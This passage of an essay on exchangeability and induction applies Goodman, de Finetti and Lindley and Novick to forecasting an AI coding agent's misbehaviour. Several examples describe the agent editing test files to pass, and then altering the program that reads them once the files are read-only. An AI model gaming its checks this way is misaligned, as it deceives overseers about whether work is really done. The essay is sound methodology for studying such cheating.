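$$Y_i = \begin{cases} X_i & \text{if } i < 1{,}000 \\ 1 - X_i & \text{if } i \geq 1{,}000 \end{cases}$$

so that $Y_i$ is 1 if the agent misbehaves before run 1,000 or behaves from then on. After 999 clean runs, all the scores are 0 under both descriptions. A tester who considers the $Y$ series exchangeable, with a uniform prior, puts the chance that $Y_{1000} = 1$ at 1/1,001. But $Y_{1000} = 0$ means that the agent misbehaves. This tester is therefore 99.9% sure of misbehaviour on the next run, from the same record and by the same rule of succession.

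Nobody can avoid the choice by treating both series as exchangeable, except in a trivial case. Suppose the $X$ series is exchangeable with latent parameter $\theta$. For the $Y$ series to be exchangeable as well, runs 1 and 1,000 must have equal chances of scoring 1, and the pair of runs 1 and 2 must have the same chance of two 1s as the pair 1 and 1,000:

$$E(\theta) = 1 - E(\theta) \qquad\text{and}\qquad E(\theta^2) = E(\theta) - E(\theta^2)$$

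The first equation gives $E(\theta) = 1/2$, and the second then gives $E(\theta^2) = 1/4$. The variance of $\theta$ is therefore zero, so the tester is certain that the rate is one half and learns nothing from any run. A tester who does learn from the runs can judge at most one of the two series to be exchangeable.

Goodman argued that we can't reject $Y$ just because its definition mentions a run number. A person who started with $Y$ could make the same complaint about $X$, which equals $Y$ before run 1,000 and $1-Y$ afterwards. He preferred descriptions that people had already used successfully for forecasting. In Brian Skyrms's Bayesian version, a description supports forecasts for a person if their beliefs about it are exchangeable or have a weaker symmetry of the same kind. The choice of description then depends on the person's beliefs, but this doesn't establish that anyone's beliefs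 are the right ones.

Knowing how an AI system is set up can often settle the question. Suppose an update to the logging software just before run 1,000 reversed the meaning of the scores, so that 1 now stands for a clean run. If the agent's behaviour is exchangeable, the logged scores are the series $Y$, and a tester who knows about the update will correct them before forecasting.

Testers often face less artificial choices of description. Suppose a tester of the coding agent makes the test files read-only halfway through a series, and the agent starts to alter the program that reads them, much as the form of cheating changed in Kouremetis's experiment. If the tester scores the runs only for editing the tests, the two halves of the series will look very different, and the tester will see only an improvement. The runs might well be exchangeable if the tester instead scores them for cheating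 by any available route.

### Why should the future be exchangeable with the past?

David Hume argued that experience can't prove that the future will resemble the past, because every argument from experience already assumes that it will. The same problem applies to exchangeability, because anyone who judges run 1,001 exchangeable with the first 1,000 already believes that swapping a past result with a future one makes no difference to the probability of the whole sequence.

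Past runs can't supply that belief by themselves. The two testers who chose $X$ and $Y$ give the same probability to every possible record of the first 999 runs, so nothing in that record can favour either of them. Suppose a cautious tester puts 99% on the hypothesis that $X$ is exchangeable and 1% on the hypothesis that $Y$ is, with uniform priors under both. After 999 clean runs the weights are still 99% and 1%, and the forecast of misbehaviour on run 1,000 is

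$$0.99\cdot\tfrac{1}{1{,}001} + 0.01\cdot\tfrac{1{,}000}{1{,}001} \approx 0.011$$

If run 1,000 is clean, the 1% falls to about 0.001%. But we can define other switched scores that change at run 1,001 or run 1,002, so the tester always needs some prior reason to give such hypotheses little weight.

De Finetti didn't think inductive inference needed a philosophical proof. Suppes, in *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought*, attributes to him a strong form of pragmatism and quotes his remark that the problem of induction "has given rise to endless controversy". On de Finetti's account, someone who judges the runs exchangeable, and isn't already certain of the rate, has to move their forecasts towards the observed frequency to keep their beliefs consistent. He considered this enough to justify the inference, since probability can't determine which opinions a person should hold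 before they have any.

Skyrms turns the argument against the sceptic about induction. A person with exchangeable beliefs must be certain that the observed frequency will converge, and must learn from the runs unless they already know the rate. The sceptic therefore can't have exchangeable beliefs about an unknown rate. They have to think that the order of the results matters, or that the runs carry no information about one another, and we can ask them why. The sceptic can also reject the weaker symmetries that Skyrms accepts as substitutes, since each still connects the past to the future.

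Zabell's history of the rule of succession covers the attempt to explain induction by probability and the limits of that attempt. Exchangeability has the same limits as a justification of induction. It shows what someone is committed to if they believe the trials are exchangeable, but that belief needs support from elsewhere.

 

A tester's grounds for judging runs exchangeable usually come from knowing how the runs were produced. An engineer can investigate whether an update just before run 1,000 could make the agent more or less likely to edit tests, even though Hume's general question about induction has no answer specific to coding agents.

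### One table, two decisions

The same numbers can support opposite decisions, depending on what an assessor knows about where they came from. Lindley and Novick's *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (1979; published in the *Annals of Statistics* in 1981) shows this with recovery data for 80 imaginary patients, half of whom received a treatment.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
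| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Treated patients recovered more often than untreated patients overall, but less often among men and among women separately. This instance of Simpson's paradox arises because most of the treated patients were men, who recover more often than women with or without treatment. Lindley and Novick suggest that the doctor may have distrusted the treatment and been reluctant to give it to women.

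A new patient arrives whose sex the doctor doesn't know. Lindley and Novick judge this patient exchangeable with the others of the same sex and treatment. The treatment can't change anyone's sex, so the chance that the patient is a man is one half with or without treatment. The chance of recovery is then $0.5\times0.6 + 0.5\times0.2 = 40\%$ with treatment and 50% without it, so the doctor should not treat the patient.

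Next they apply the same numbers to a different example. The columns become a white and a black variety of a plant, the rows become tall and short plants, and the entries count plants with a high yield. Height is partly a result of the variety, so a new white plant has the same 75% chance of growing tall as the old ones. The bottom row is now the relevant one, so a farmer should plant the white variety.

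A tester could meet either case when comparing new and old instructions for the coding agent, with the instructions as columns and counts of honest repairs as entries. If the rows are precise and ambiguous tasks, the tester should keep the old instructions, but if the rows are short and long runs, and the instructions affect run length, the new ones are better. The tester cannot decide between these readings by any calculation on the 80 scores. Lindley and Novick avoid the word "cause" because they found no satisfactory mathematical definition of it, but the judgement clearly draws on knowledge of what affects what.

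Exchangeability can also hold in one direction only. In another of their examples, 20 of 100 patients have a disease, and a test is positive for 16 of them and for 24 of the 80 healthy patients. For a new patient from the same population, a positive result means a 40% chance of disease. In a city where only 2% of people have the disease, the test may have the same error rates, but a positive result means only about a 5% chance of disease. The same applies to a judge that flags edited tests. Its error rates may carry over from a trial set to ordinary use even if the share of flagged runs that really contain an edit does not.

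### Symmetry from knowledge and symmetry from ignorance

Lindley and Novick get the figure of one half for the unknown patient "in default of other knowledge". Symmetry based on a lack of knowledge differs from symmetry based on knowing that a sampler draws fresh random numbers for each run. They quote the statistician R. A. Fisher, who held that a probability statement requires knowledge of the whole population and ignorance of how to pick out parts of it with different frequencies.

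A judgement of exchangeability can reflect ignorance of how the trials differ, which is easy to mistake for a finding that they are alike. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) recounts that Oscar Kempthorne asked in 1972 whether an exchangeable prior for schools could be realistic when records showed that schools differ widely. Exchangeable schools can differ widely, since the judgement is only that nobody can tell beforehand which will do better. But Kempthorne's objection applies if the records show which schools will do better, because an assessor who has those records and ignores them can't claim ignorance.

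Suppose two testers each treat 200 repair tasks as exchangeable. The first drew the tasks at random from a company's queue, while the second found them in a folder and doesn't know how they got there. Both then learn that half of the company's tasks come from a team that writes vague instructions. For the first tester, the order of the tasks still carries no information, provided that nobody has labelled them by team. The second has to consider whether the first 100 tasks came from one team and the rest from the other. The two testers' forecasts may have been identical before the news, but the second tester's judgement of exchangeability was much easier to overturn.

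Random allocation also makes other people more likely to share an assessor's belief that nothing except the treatment distinguishes the groups. Lindley and Novick don't think it is strictly necessary, because an assessor could hold that belief after allocating treatments thoughtfully. They also recommend balancing the groups first for anything that might matter, and checking the random allocation before using it, since in a small sample it will always coincide with some other difference. A tester comparing two sets of instructions could therefore balance ambiguous and precise tasks between them, and otherwise assign tasks at random.

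Statisticians who never mention exchangeability still make judgements about it. Draper, Hodges and colleagues (1993), in *Exchangeability and Data Analysis*, argue that judgements of similarity are more basic than judgements of probability and underlie all statistical work, including work that uses no probability model. An engineer who averages 100 scores and publishes the result as "the cheating rate" uses no prior, but has still judged those 100 runs similar enough to combine.

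One way to make the decision explicit is to list the circumstances that could affect the result. Porta Mana, Månsson and Björk (2007), in *The Laplace-Jaynes approach to induction*, build an account of induction on this idea and offer it as a complement, and sometimes an alternative, to de Finetti's. Suppose one circumstance $c$ holds throughout a series, such as the agent having permission to change the test files, and the runs are independent given $c$ with edit probability $q_c$. Then

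$$P(\text{record}) = \sum_c P(c)\, q_c^{\,k}(1-q_c)^{n-k}$$

This has the same form as de Finetti's formula, but each value of the latent parameter now comes with a description of the conditions that would produce it. The tester can ask whether those conditions stay fixed from run to run, and whether they will hold for the run to be forecast.

It also helps to allow for the possibility that exchangeability is wrong. Suppose the agent has ten clean runs and then edits the tests in the next ten. A tester who is certain of exchangeability, with a uniform prior, must forecast an edit on run 21 with probability 1/2. Another tester initially gives 95% probability to that model and 5% to a model with separate uniform priors for the chance of an edit after a clean run and after an edit. The record is about 1,760 times as probable under the second model, so this tester's probability for that model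 rises to 99% and the forecast of an edit rises to about 90%. This tester's beliefs were never exchangeable, because even a 5% doubt about order makes some orders more probable than others.

### What an assessor should state

An assessor who publishes a forecast should state which series it concerns, which kinds of trial it separates, and which differences it ignores. For the coding agent, the statement might look like this:

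| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The series | Repair tasks drawn by lot from one company's October queue, with the model version, instructions, tools and temperature fixed, and with memory wiped and files restored before each run |
| The kinds of trial | Ambiguous and precise tasks, with a separate but related rate for each |
| The differences ignored | Time of day, server load and programming language |

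The tester should give a reason for ignoring each difference between runs. They might ignore server load because runs at busy and quiet hours gave similar rates, which is evidence. If they ignore the programming language only because nobody recorded it, they should disclose that, so that readers can tell whether the judgement is based on knowledge or ignorance. The tester should also give the prior and the probability that the runs to be forecast don't belong to the series.

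Other people can then correct the forecast with information the assessor lacked. If Ben lists memory among the differences he ignored, Ana can see that her log would change his forecast. If he publishes only the 25% figure, she can't tell whether he considered memory and dismissed it or never knew the agent had any.
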